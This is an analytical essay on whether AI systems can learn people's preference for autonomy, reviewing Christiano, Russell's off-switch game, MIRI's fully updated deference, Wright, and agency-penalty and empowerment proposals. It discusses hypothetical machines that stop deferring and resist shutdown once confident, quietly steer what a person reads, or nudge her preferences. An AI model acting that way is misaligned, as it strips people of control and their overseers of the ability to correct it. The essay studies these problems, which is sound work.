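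She didn't trust the machine to find the preference for autonomy unaided, because human autonomy seemed to her a complex concept and therefore hard to learn. The machine would have to recognise, for example, that people have little autonomy in a future in which it manipulates them. She proposed that researchers build explicit models of the preference. She also hoped that such a model would help with corrigibility, the property that lets people correct a machine or switch it off, since she thought people want corrigible machines mainly because they want autonomy.

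### Christiano's reply

The computer scientist Paul Christiano doubted that an explicit model of the preference for autonomy would be much use. He called the preference messy and thought it was probably too entangled with other preferences to have a simple definition. More importantly, he thought the machine wouldn't need an explicit model. A person doesn't lock her current goal in place, and she predictably turns down actions that would greatly reduce her autonomy, so any set of preferences that explains her short-term behaviour must explain this too. A model that roughly reproduces her behaviour will therefore learn the preference from the data it already has, even if no one has defined autonomy. Christiano said a machine that couldn't manage even that wouldn't be much use for anything else. He allowed that someone might take this as an argument against value learning in general.

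Taylor agreed that a good learner should pick up the preference for autonomy. At first she thought a difficulty remained if the machine used the model's internal representation of what a person wants, and not only its predictions. Christiano replied that the machine would use the representation to predict that person's preferences about new kinds of plans. Taylor then agreed that if the machine had failed to learn the preference for autonomy, its predictions would be wrong, and that a system that correctly learned abstract human preferences would learn this one too.

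She still had two reasons for studying it. She wanted some explanation of why the preference would be in the machine's hypothesis space at all, especially if its designers meant it to learn only fairly concrete preferences, such as which form to fill in. Her main reason was corrigibility. She imagined a simple planner that breaks a large goal into subgoals and prefers plans that leave it free to change them, and she wanted to know what kind of assistant it would choose to build. She suspected that the assistant would be corrigible, and that this might be informative even if the planner was much simpler than a human.

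Taylor conceded only that a machine which succeeds in learning abstract preferences will also learn the preference for autonomy. Neither she nor Christiano claimed to know how to build such a machine, and Christiano was the more pessimistic of the two. He thought the problem of inferring a person's goals from her behaviour was probably ill-posed, and he preferred approaches that avoided it. His claim was that whoever solves the general problem won't have to solve autonomy separately, not that machines will learn to respect it.

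Even that depends on what "roughly reproduces" means. Suppose a record contains 1,000 of a woman's choices, and in five of them somebody offered to take lasting control of part of her life. A model that gets only those five wrong is 99.5 per cent accurate. By most standards it has learned her behaviour very well, yet it has missed the preference Taylor was worried about. Average accuracy is based on a sum over all the choices, so a rare, important one counts for little, but the harm from getting it wrong may be closer to Armstrong's minimum.

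People's behaviour is also weaker evidence of a wish not to lock in their goals than Christiano suggested. People lock in goals on purpose when they marry or put their savings where they can't touch them, and when they don't, they may simply have no means of doing so. The woman applying to the bank can't ensure on Monday that she will still be pursuing the job on Wednesday. She may want to stay free to change her mind, or she may want the job but have goals that drift whether she likes it or not. Both explanations are consistent with her applying on Monday and giving up on Wednesday, but a machine able to hold her to Monday's plan should do so only if the second is true. Evidence from people who turned down offers to bind them to a goal would help to separate the two, so Christiano's remark about declined actions is more persuasive than his remark about goals that people leave unlocked.

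### Wanting to stay in control of one's machines

Christiano had described a less demanding kind of learner in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay that Taylor drew on. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on without her if she died. It may pursue different subgoals from hers if it predicts that they would serve her real aims better. A narrow learner learns the subgoals she actually has, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with those. It may correct mistakes, but only those she would recognise as mistakes.

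The subgoals he listed include gaining resources, understanding better what one wants, and "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy." He thought a machine might learn such goals robustly and use all its ingenuity to pursue them, keeping whatever it acquired under human control if its users preferred that. It would need a sound concept of meaningful control, but it wouldn't need to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict. It could also keep consulting its users as circumstances changed.

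The distinction affects the strength of Tyler's argument. If people want control over their machines only as a subgoal, an ambitious learner that has identified their final aims could discard that control once it had a better plan. A narrow learner would have no reason to do so, because it is trying to serve the subgoal itself. It would help the aunt with her sums, whereas an ambitious learner might conclude that she really wants financial security and take the account book away. So a machine can preserve people's autonomy even if they value it only as a means, provided the machine doesn't try to serve their further aims instead.

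A narrow learner still faces Taylor's problem, because its targets are the ones that keep changing. Christiano also conceded that narrow learning might not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make long-term plans much better than any human plan, and people would eventually want to use them. He hoped that people working with such assistants could build sophisticated plans step by step, or that the machine could help them deliberate with fewer errors, but he said the relationship between narrow learning and the larger problem of control was not well understood.

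### Plans unlike any in the training data

Both came to see their remaining disagreement as one about transfer, meaning whether a preference learned in familiar situations carries over to very different ones. The record of human life contains many people who hang up on salesmen, quarrel with their parents or refuse to sign a contract, but nobody whose assistant quietly arranged what she read for a month so that she would never hear of the nursing course. A learner has to recognise that this plan takes away the same thing a pushy salesman would, even though the woman never objects and nothing in the plan looks like pressure.

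Christiano's test protects the woman only if the machine predicts how she would respond to a full and honest description of the plan beforehand, which would probably be with a refusal. If it instead predicts how she would react during the month, it will predict contentment, because the plan works by keeping her from noticing. Ordinary behaviour provides few examples of how people respond to such descriptions, since they are seldom told honestly how somebody means to manipulate them.

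Taylor's sketch has a related difficulty with translation. The machine may predict the world far better than the woman does and describe it in terms she has never used, while her preferences are about things like friends, jobs and being left to decide. Something has to convert the machine's description into hers, and Taylor thought this converter would need to be extremely powerful and reliable. One of Taylor's alternatives avoids the need for a converter by choosing plans that look good given the woman's own understanding of the world. This loses the benefit of the machine's better predictions, and a plan can look good to her because she doesn't know what it would do.

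Christiano thought it better to study when human judgements of any kind transfer to unfamiliar situations than to study autonomy by itself. He expected mostly discouraging answers without a major conceptual advance. If researchers did achieve reliable transfer, he saw little need for a detailed theory of this one preference. Taylor's interest in a simple model makes most sense if they don't achieve it, or can't tell whether they have. If designers are unsure whether the machine has learned what manipulation is, they have some reason to protect people's control over it separately, before it starts proposing unfamiliar plans.

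## Stuart Russell's machine that leaves people to tie their own shoelaces

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, shares Christiano's expectation that a good learner would pick up the preference for autonomy, but he makes it part of a plan for the whole field. He thinks AI researchers went wrong by giving machines fixed objectives, which the machines pursue regardless of what else people care about. His book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead. The machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. It would be hard to find a better-informed observer than such a machine, because Russell defines behaviour so broadly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast interview about the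 book, he includes everything people have ever done, from every text, film and television broadcast to the silence of somebody who dislikes a question.

### A machine that refuses to help

People ask Russell whether a machine like this would end human autonomy. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says it wouldn't, because in the long run human beings "do not want to be enfeebled" by depending on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities. A machine that served human preferences would have to serve this one too, so it would help people only as far as they kept their autonomy. Sometimes it would refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when it is time for a child to learn.

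The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, found this image patronising. Russell agreed that parent and child are the wrong model, since people are supposed to be in charge of their machines, but said he knew of no better one in nature or society. The refusal is also a problem, because somebody who asks for help with her shoelaces has made a choice, and the machine overrides it to protect her ability to tie them. By Russell's own principle, the machine may refuse only if she would prefer that, taking her life as a whole.

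A person might be better off if a machine sometimes left her to tie her own shoelaces. Suppose the machine saves her one unit of effort each time it ties them, but after a hundred mornings without practice she can no longer tie them herself, which is a loss of 150 units to her. Help looks like a gain on any one morning, but over the hundred mornings she gains 100 units and loses 150. A machine that considered one morning at a time would never refuse to help, whereas one that compared whole futures would make sure she got some practice. It could also explain this tradeoff to her and let her decide. If she dislikes having a machine refuse her, Russell's principles favour the explanation, so his example may not be the best illustration of his view.

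### Skills that nobody needs

Russell is less confident that people will keep wanting to be competent. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning the skills that keep society going, and they did it because they had to. Schools and prizes reward learning, but he thinks people value it mostly because it has been useful, and that the habit might decay quickly once machines did the useful work. Wiblin suggested that curiosity would keep people learning. Russell replied that curiosity depends on circumstances too, and that children raised by wolves don't study physics. He told 80,000 Hours that what people find fulfilling is "highly culture dependent." He also mentioned E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine looks after everybody and people do little except listen to lectures, a future he thinks would be a disaster.

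If the wish for competence depends on need, an observer who could find it in people today might not find it in Forster's characters. A machine that served whoever was alive would help this generation a little and a later one a great deal, without making a mistake. The later people wouldn't share Russell's opinion that this was a disaster. He could appeal to people alive now, many of whom would hate their grandchildren to live like that. But then the machine would have to give the dead some say over the living, and the three principles don't specify how much. Russell said he had no solution, and that societies would need to work on their culture and education as well as their machines.

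The machine might also cause the change. Russell suspects that social media algorithms get more clicks partly by making users more predictable, though he called this hypothetical because he hadn't seen the companies' code. A machine rewarded when people are satisfied could similarly increase its reward by making them fond of being helped. Their contentment would then reflect an adaptive preference that the machine had produced.

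### What refusing a helper reveals

If β = 1, the exponential choice model gives a fairly exact answer to whether the machine could find the preference in someone alive today. Suppose that tied laces are worth 5 to a woman, tying them costs her 1 in effort, and leaving them untied is worth 0. Hypothesis A is that she gives no weight to tying them herself, and hypothesis B is that tying them herself is worth another 2. The table adds two rival hypotheses, that she simply cares more about having her laces tied and that she thinks the helper ties a poor knot.

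| Hypothesis | Value of tying them herself | Value of accepting free help | Chance she ties them when nobody offers help | Chance she refuses help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doing it herself adds nothing | 4 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.27 |
| A, but tied laces are worth 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.998 | 0.27 |
| B: doing it herself adds 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| C: the helper's knot is worth only 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.73 |

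When nobody offers help, A and B predict almost the same behaviour. The machine would have to see her tie her laces on about 320 mornings in a row before the odds favoured B by 148 to 1. Even then it would have no reason to prefer B to the second hypothesis, which makes exactly the same predictions.

An offer of free help changes this. Each refusal is about 2.7 times as likely under B as under A, so five refusals in a row favour B by about 148 to 1. They favour B equally strongly over the hypothesis that she cares more about tied laces, because someone who only wants her laces tied should welcome the help, however much she wants them tied. A machine that started out thinking A and B equally likely would now be more than 99 per cent sure of B. If it had started at a thousand to one against B, it would now be at about seven to one against, and two more refusals would bring it to roughly even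 odds.

But the machine can't tell B from C from the refusals alone, because a woman who expects the helper's knot to come undone also refuses 73 per cent of the time. A small payment for accepting help wouldn't distinguish them either, because it would make both women more willing by the same amount. The machine needs to change something that matters under only one hypothesis. It could let her inspect its knot until she agreed that it was as good as her own. Her refusals should then fall to 27 per cent if C is right and stay at 73 per cent if B is right. Freundt and colleagues used the same idea when they matched two gambles before asking people to pay for the choice.

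Everyday life seldom provides this kind of evidence. A great many people tie their shoes without anyone offering to do it for them, and the helpers who do turn up are often clumsy or expect gratitude, so even a very large record of behaviour may contain few relevant mornings. Written evidence is more promising, since novelists and diarists often say why somebody turned down help, and Russell expects machines to learn a good deal from novels. The machine could also ask her. Even if it established B, it would still have to find out whether those 2 units came from enjoying the task or from wanting to stay in practice in case the helper broke down.

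### When every preference fits the behaviour

These calculations assume that the woman usually picks what she likes better. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a machine could infer without that assumption. The paper separates a person's reward, meaning what she wants, from her planner, meaning whatever turns those wants into actions, including forgetfulness and bias. The machine can observe only the behaviour that the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. This holds even if the machine can already predict exactly what she would do in every situation, so that watching her would give it no new information.

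The woman who refuses help 73 per cent of the time may like tying her own laces and usually choose what she likes. Or she may dislike it just as much and systematically tend to choose what she likes less. Reversing the sign of every value and of β leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. A machine that adopted the second account would tie her laces for her, despite her refusals, in order to help her. Offering her different options wouldn't expose the error, because both accounts predict the same probabilities for every set of options.

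Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cited this work for its conclusion that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A sensible account of a person needs a long program because it has to describe her particular biases. Some silly accounts are much shorter, such as that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, or that she wants nothing and acts this way regardless. These need little more than a description of her behaviour, which every account must contain in some form. The reversed account is about as long as the sensible one. They acknowledge a gap in the argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and they claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define.

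They conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions," which the machine can't derive from observation. They describe this as an instance of Hume's problem about moving from "is" to "ought." The comparison is loose, because what the woman wants is itself a fact about her.

Their result concerns whether an observer could discover a preference for autonomy, and leaves open whether anyone should respect it. It gives the specification view some support, because the designers have to build in some assumptions, but those assumptions need not mention autonomy. Assuming that people usually choose what they like better is enough to dismiss the reversed account, and everyone already assumes this about other people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

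Finer assumptions are harder to agree on. If the machine assumes the woman is confused and sets β at 0.2, her refusals count for less, and five of them favour B by only 2.7 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 when β = 1. Assumptions also affect whether the machine can recognise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates or overrides someone when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own standards. That fits the nephew's stories about tax fines well, but a machine can apply the test only if it already knows the woman's standards.

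### People who are still finding out what they like

A record of behaviour can also mislead when the person hadn't yet discovered her own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies an observer who watches somebody learn, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

Their weaker model of the learner requires only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer of such a person can learn which action she prefers but can't count on learning anything more. The proof uses the case of someone who does the same thing every time. She makes no poor choices whether she loves that action or likes all the actions equally, so no method of inference can tell the two apart. A woman who has tied her own laces every morning for forty years may be devoted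 to it or may not care at all. Knowing her favourite among the old options is therefore little help in judging whether she would want a new kind of helper.

The stronger model is the exponential one plus the assumption that her estimates of what things are worth gradually approach the truth. She sometimes chooses the worse option, and how often she does so indicates how much worse she thinks it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who infers the options' worth from how often she chooses each one can become accurate on average, provided it knows β and she tries every option at some point.

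The observer may take a while to learn that the woman has come to value tying her own laces. Suppose she places no value on it at first and refuses help on 27 mornings out of 100. Later she finds that doing it herself is worth 2 to her, and she refuses on 73 out of 100. An observer who pooled all 200 mornings would find that she refused half the time, and infer that doing it herself was worth 1. If the record held a thousand of the later mornings instead of 100, the estimate would rise to about 1.8.

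The guarantee also assumes that she does find out. A child whose machine has always tied her laces may never learn whether she would have liked doing it, and the machine would only have a record of her accepting its help. Like Mill's contented majority, she would never have properly tried the alternative. To learn what people want, Russell's machine has to leave them enough to do themselves that they can find out what they want.

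### When the machine stops asking

Russell relies on the machine being uncertain about what people want, as well as on its having learned that they want autonomy. He told the Future of Life Institute that a machine with a fixed objective would never ask permission, because it treats the objective as all there is to know about what people want. An uncertain machine has a reason to check its plans with someone and to let that person switch it off.

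*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this claim. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch the robot off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because good plans go ahead and bad ones don't. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, but this advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

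That game leaves out the time it takes to ask and the nuisance asking can be. Suppose an act is worth 10 to a woman if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and asking her first subtracts 0.2 either way. If the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants it, acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 5.8, since she will stop the act if she doesn't want it. At 99 per cent, acting without asking is worth 9.8 and asking 9.7. The two are equal at 98 per cent, and above that the machine stops asking.

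People also give wrong answers. If the woman misjudges 5 per cent of the plans the machine puts to her, it stops asking once it is 93 per cent confident, and if she misjudges 20 per cent, it stops at 78 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of consequence, and think that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

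So whether an eighty-year-old aunt gets a say would depend on how often the machine expected her to be wrong. Sidgwick's criterion is whether people provide for themselves better than others would. Russell's machine would apply a similar test to one decision at a time, and would estimate the answer itself.

In these calculations the machine asks only because it needs information. If the woman also values being asked for its own sake, the machine has a reason to ask even when it is certain of the answer. If she never errs, that value only has to exceed the 0.2 lost by asking. If she is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it has to exceed 0.7, because she will occasionally block an act worth 10 to her, and at 20 per cent it has to exceed 2.2. In the payment experiments, the average premium for deciding was roughly 5 to 15 per cent of what was at stake, or 0.5 to 1.5 if the stake here is 10. On those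 figures, a machine that was certain would never consult a woman who errs 20 per cent of the time, but would consult one who errs 5 per cent of the time unless her premium was below 0.7. Premiums for weightier decisions may be much higher.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has asked what happens when the machine's uncertainty runs out. *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine that is unsure of its true goal and believes that people know it. Letting them switch it off may look better than guessing, but it would do better still to study them until it had learned all it could and then pursue the goal itself. It would then have "fully updated" and have no further reason to defer. A capable machine could foresee this, so it would have a reason to avoid being switched off even while it was still uncertain.

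Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the machine can fully achieve only one, for a value of 10 if it chooses the right goal and nothing otherwise. If it guesses now, it can expect about 3.3. If people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, they achieve 6, so deferring is better than guessing. But if the machine stays on, keeps watching and acts once it knows which goal is right, it achieves 10. The article also considers making part of the uncertainty impossible to resolve. The machine would then have no reason to wait for an answer, and would act on the average of the remaining goals.

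If the machine has learned the right goal, none of this is obviously bad, and switching it off would be a waste. The danger is that it finishes learning with the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine that has correctly learned people's favourite colour and fills the universe with paperclips in that colour. The post also relays an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the argument.

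Russell objected that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other goal from the start. A machine that began with a wide range of possibilities would normally keep acting cautiously and asking permission. He added that if the designers had excluded people's true preferences but included a version that was 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning values only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He compared such a rule to a correct algorithm for square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a huge number.

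Yudkowsky agreed that having a machine learn values is an improvement on writing them all down, but replied that the machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that any learning rule people now know how to state would give the machine values far from human ones, and that it would then resist correction. Astral Codex Ten did not take a side, but described the disagreement as being about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct.

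The shoelace example suggests how a machine could fail to learn that people value autonomy. Suppose its designers included hypotheses about how much people care about having their laces tied and how good the machine's knot is, but forgot that people might like doing things themselves. When the woman keeps refusing help, the machine infers that its knot is poor and improves it. When she still refuses, it infers that she is an unreliable judge of knots. Each inference is sensible given the available hypotheses, but the machine ends up quite confident in its conclusions and asks her less often than before.

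Russell could say that the designers should have included the missing hypothesis, which would be easy in this case. It is harder to include forms of the preference that nobody has thought of, such as objecting to an assistant that quietly arranges what one reads. His figure of 99.9 per cent also assumes that a small error in the machine's model does people only a little harm. In Armstrong's toy model, people could lose everything if a single value were omitted. If that value was autonomy, they might not feel that they had kept nearly everything.

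The learning view has a good answer to Yudkowsky if the machine has learned that a person values being asked, and values it enough. The machine would then keep consulting her even after it had fully updated, because it would have a reason to ask besides needing information. But a machine that had missed this preference would ask only to get information, so it would ask less as it grew more confident, and she would have fewer chances to point out what it had missed.

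### Wright's Kantian objection

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright thinks a machine could get a person's preferences right and still fail to respect the person. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) welcomes Russell's rejection of fixed objectives but disputes his view, shared with economists, that people's objectives are preferences over complete future lives. Wright follows Kant in holding that respect is owed to people's capacity to act on moral reasons, and argues that machines should interpret human behaviour as an attempt to exercise that capacity.

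Wright's example is a patient who declines a treatment that would serve her overall good, because she is afraid of the pain. Wright thinks the economic account can explain this only as a mistake that better information would correct. She finds it more plausible that the patient knows she ought to have the treatment and is giving in to her fear. A machine built to satisfy preferences might infer that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian machine would assume that she wants to be happy and that the treatment would help, but not that she has really chosen it. It would respect her decision first, and then help her to overcome her fear.

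The preference-satisfying machine might help with the patient's fear too. Wright objects that it would do so to get her through the treatment without protest, and would treat her choice only as a means to her overall good. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to her, the pain subtracts 3, and having her refusal respected is worth some further amount. The machine would respect the refusal only if that amount exceeded 7. Wright's objection applies whatever the amount, because the machine has put the patient's decision on the same scale as her pain.

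Russell's position does leave room for this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that what people do differs from what they prefer, and that AI systems could help them notice the difference and change their behavior. He was talking mainly about climate change and the treatment of animals. But a machine that distinguishes a person's actions from her preferences can also treat her refusal as an action that doesn't reflect what she prefers.

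The best reply is that people have preferences about how others treat them, as well as about how things turn out. Wright anticipates part of this when she says that if the patient had strong preferences against manipulation, the machine would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. But the patient may strongly object to that too. If the machine has learned this and gives it enough weight, it will tell her the truth, offer to help with her fear and accept her answer, as Wright's Kantian machine would. Wright also holds that machines can do what is right but cannot freely choose it because it is right. So unless the two machines behaved differently, it is hard to say what the Kantian one would have that one well taught to satisfy preferences would lack.

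The two machines would treat some people differently. If a patient doesn't much mind how others handle her, the preference-satisfying machine has little reason not to soothe her with a convenient story, but the Kantian machine would still owe her the truth. The objection is therefore strongest for people who care least about their own autonomy, including those taught not to care by their upbringing or their machines.

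One difficulty with Wright's proposal is that the machine would have to tell what a patient has decided from what she merely fears, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, behaviour alone can't settle that. Treating people as acting on reasons would be one of the normative assumptions they say designers must supply, but someone would still have to turn it into a rule for interpreting what people do. A machine that followed that rule would also have to let a frightened patient refuse a treatment that could save her life. Doctors already work under a similar requirement, since the court in Canterbury's case did not allow them to hide a risk merely because the patient might say no.

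## Proposals that write human agency into the machine's objective

Taylor wanted researchers to model the preference for autonomy explicitly, so that a machine wouldn't have to find it unaided. Several later proposals don't rely on the preference at all. Their designers put a measure of people's agency, roughly their power to affect what happens, directly into what the machine maximises, even if the machine has never seen anyone want agency. This is the most literal form of the specification view. It needs a formula for agency, and much depends on its details.

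### Why agency might need its own term

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue against what they see as the usual standard for a safe machine, that it should do what people intend. They think this isn't enough because intentions aren't fixed. A machine that people consult every day can change what they intend, and the easiest way to satisfy them may then be to give them simpler, more predictable wants. This could happen even if the machine had no malice or desire for power.

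They also think people would not notice. On one well-supported theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. When the two match, the person feels in control. A woman can therefore tell when somebody else has moved her arm, but not when somebody else has given her the idea of moving it. She could lose most of her actual control and still feel in control.

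Mitelut and his co-authors also cite brain-scan studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as which hand a person would use to press a button, better than chance several seconds before the person moved. They suggest that a machine able to predict people's choices well enough, for example with 30 per cent accuracy, might be said to pre-empt their agency. This argument seems weaker, because the nephew can predict with near certainty that his aunt will do her accounts on Sunday, and that takes nothing away from her. He would threaten her agency only if he used the prediction to steer her.

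The evidence about the feeling of control is more useful because it bears on the objection that respect for agency already seems to be part of what people intend. Someone who asks a machine to cure cancer doesn't want it to enslave the patients. Mitelut and colleagues reply that agency has to be a separate and primary class of goals. They add that the objection doesn't fit how most safety researchers work, which is to rely on people to judge what the machine does. If those people don't notice a gradual loss of control, a machine that has learned their judgements perfectly won't detect it either.

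That is a good reply if the machine learns from people's approval after the event. It is weaker against the test suggested by Christiano's argument, in which the machine predicts how a person would respond to an honest description of the plan beforehand. She can understand the description without feeling the loss. The paper also concedes that intent alignment would be acceptable if the machine's task included preserving people's long-term agency, so part of the disagreement is about where to state that requirement.

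### A penalty for lost goals

Mitelut and his co-authors define agency as a person's future ability to choose goals that serve her well-being. She needs several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she picks. They call having the goals "non-domination", a term they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who normally uses it to mean not being at the mercy of someone else's power. If the nephew could take the account book away whenever he liked but kindly doesn't, his aunt is still dominated in Pettit's sense, and a formula that counts goals would miss this because she has plenty of them.

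Their formula adds up the value of the goals available to a person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here f(g) is what goal g contributes to her long-term well-being, allowing for how able she is to achieve it. She may misjudge this, and the paper argues that machines must increasingly make such evaluations. So if the aunt thinks her accounts matter a great deal and the machine rates them lower, the machine's figure could go into the sum. Although the paper defends agency, a footnote suggests that AI systems that choose people's goals for them might turn out safer, and better for well-being, than systems that pursue the goals people chose. The measure protects a person's supply of good options, and to some extent her ability to use them, but not her authority to decide which ones are good.

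With a plain sum, a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, the paper multiplies the value of each goal by a factor U:

K = U₁ · f(g₁ after the action) + U₂ · f(g₂ after the action) + …

U is 1 if the goal is worth at least as much after the action as before, and ζ (zeta) if it is worth less. The machine then chooses the action a with the highest total:

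expected human approval of a, given the person's intent + K(a)

In the full version, K covers everyone the action affects. Mitelut and his co-authors say the penalty allows for the possibility that no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency.

The formula as printed doesn't have this effect when a person loses a goal entirely. Suppose she has two goals worth 4 each, and the machine can raise one to 9 by damaging the other. The paper gives no value for ζ, so this example uses 0.5. The last column of the table shows a possible fix, which subtracts half of any value a goal has lost.

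| Value of the two goals afterwards | Plain sum | Printed penalty | Repaired penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (left alone) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Under the printed formula, destroying the second goal scores 9, which is better than leaving both alone. The multiplier ζ applies to a goal's remaining value, so the deduction is 1.5 for slight damage, 0.5 for severe damage and nothing for total loss. Changing ζ doesn't help, because a destroyed goal has a value of zero, and multiplying that by any ζ still gives zero. A negative ζ is worse. With ζ at −1, a goal whose value has fallen to 1 counts as −1, so the machine would score higher by destroying it.

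The repaired version is

K = sum of the goals' values after the action − λ · (total value lost by the goals that fell)

The λ (lambda) sets how heavily losses count. Any λ above 0.25 stops the machine from trading 4 and 4 for 9 and 0. But if the machine could raise the first goal to 20 instead of 9, λ would have to be above 3, and a still larger gain would require a still higher λ. A designer who wants no gain to make up for such a loss has to forbid any action that takes a goal below some floor, rather than weigh gains against losses. And because people also lose goals through age and bad luck, the machine should measure its effect against what would have happened without it, not against what the person had the day before.

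The mistake is probably a slip, since the text makes the intended idea clear. But a machine that followed the printed equation would give the least weight to the losses its designers most wanted to prevent, so writing a value down doesn't guarantee that the machine will protect it.

### Nudges that add up

The paper also reports some small computer simulations. In the simplest, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions. The actions give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth 1 on average. A machine watches 10,000 choices, updates its estimate of each action's value after every reward, and favours the action with the highest estimate. Over ten runs it favoured the four actions 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, although the person had no preference among them.

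This happens because the machine gives recent rewards a lot of weight, so its estimates of the riskier actions swing widely and are often the highest by chance. A machine that averaged all past rewards equally would have much steadier estimates. The simulation shows that a machine with perfect information about rewards can still develop favourites, but nobody in the simulation loses agency, because the machine doesn't influence the person.

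In the later simulations, random outside influences raise and lower the value the person places on each of the four actions. Without a machine, the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. The simulations then add a machine that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation raises that action's value to the person. Although this increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, by the end of 10,000 steps the person chooses almost nothing but the recommended action.

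A rough calculation shows how such a small influence can determine the result. Suppose each random push is somewhere between −1 and 1. Over 10,000 steps the pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving the value about 58 away from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 that favours the same action at every step adds 50 over the same period.

Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, but the simulated person also ends up with much more reward than she had without the machine. Somebody who cares only about reward would say the machine had helped her by teaching her to love one thing and supplying it. Anyone who calls this a loss must already think that it matters how she came to love it, or that the abandoned options were worth keeping. The simulation can't establish either claim. It also assumes that recommending something makes people value it more, without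 limit, which an experiment with real people would need to test.

Limiting the machine to its knowledge of the person's original values helped only partly. Her choices stayed more varied when the experimenters capped how far the machine could shift an action's value. This cap limits manipulation, but it differs from the penalty in the equations, which they didn't simulate.

Applying either remedy seems to require knowing a good deal about people, because somebody has to list the goals and decide what each is worth. The paper says that modelling every affected person's future would probably be intractable, and suggests checking proposed actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The diplomats who drafted that document had long experience of what people want and of what governments do to them. A machine that used their list would therefore be relying on other people's observations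 of human life.

The paper also considers whether people might reasonably give up their agency, as single cells did when they joined to form larger organisms. It responds by questioning who would have the right to decide this for everyone, and whether handing nearly all control to machines could ever be completely safe. The safety concern doesn't depend on anyone wanting autonomy.

### Empowerment and two doors

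Other researchers have tried to avoid listing goals altogether. They use a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; S)

A is what the person does, S is the state of the world some time later, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much one could learn about S by finding out A. The unit is usually the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

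Suppose a woman stands in a hall and can take the left door or the right. If one leads to the kitchen and the other to the garden, her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If both lead to the kitchen, it is 0, because her choice makes no difference. It is also 0 if a robot carries her to the garden whichever door she picks, even if she wanted to go there. If each door leads to the wrong place one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. Empowerment therefore depends on both having a choice and being able to carry it out.

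A robot that maximises a person's empowerment would unlock doors and clear paths without asking where she is going. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with inferring her goal. In one test, a simulated person on a grid is surrounded by blocks that only the robot can move. When the robot's list of two possible goals included the true one, goal inference always succeeded and took 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't on the list, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. The empowering robot always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps.

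Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further information. A shoelace-tying machine has the same problem if its designers forgot that people might like doing things themselves. Empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a list of goals that could be wrong.

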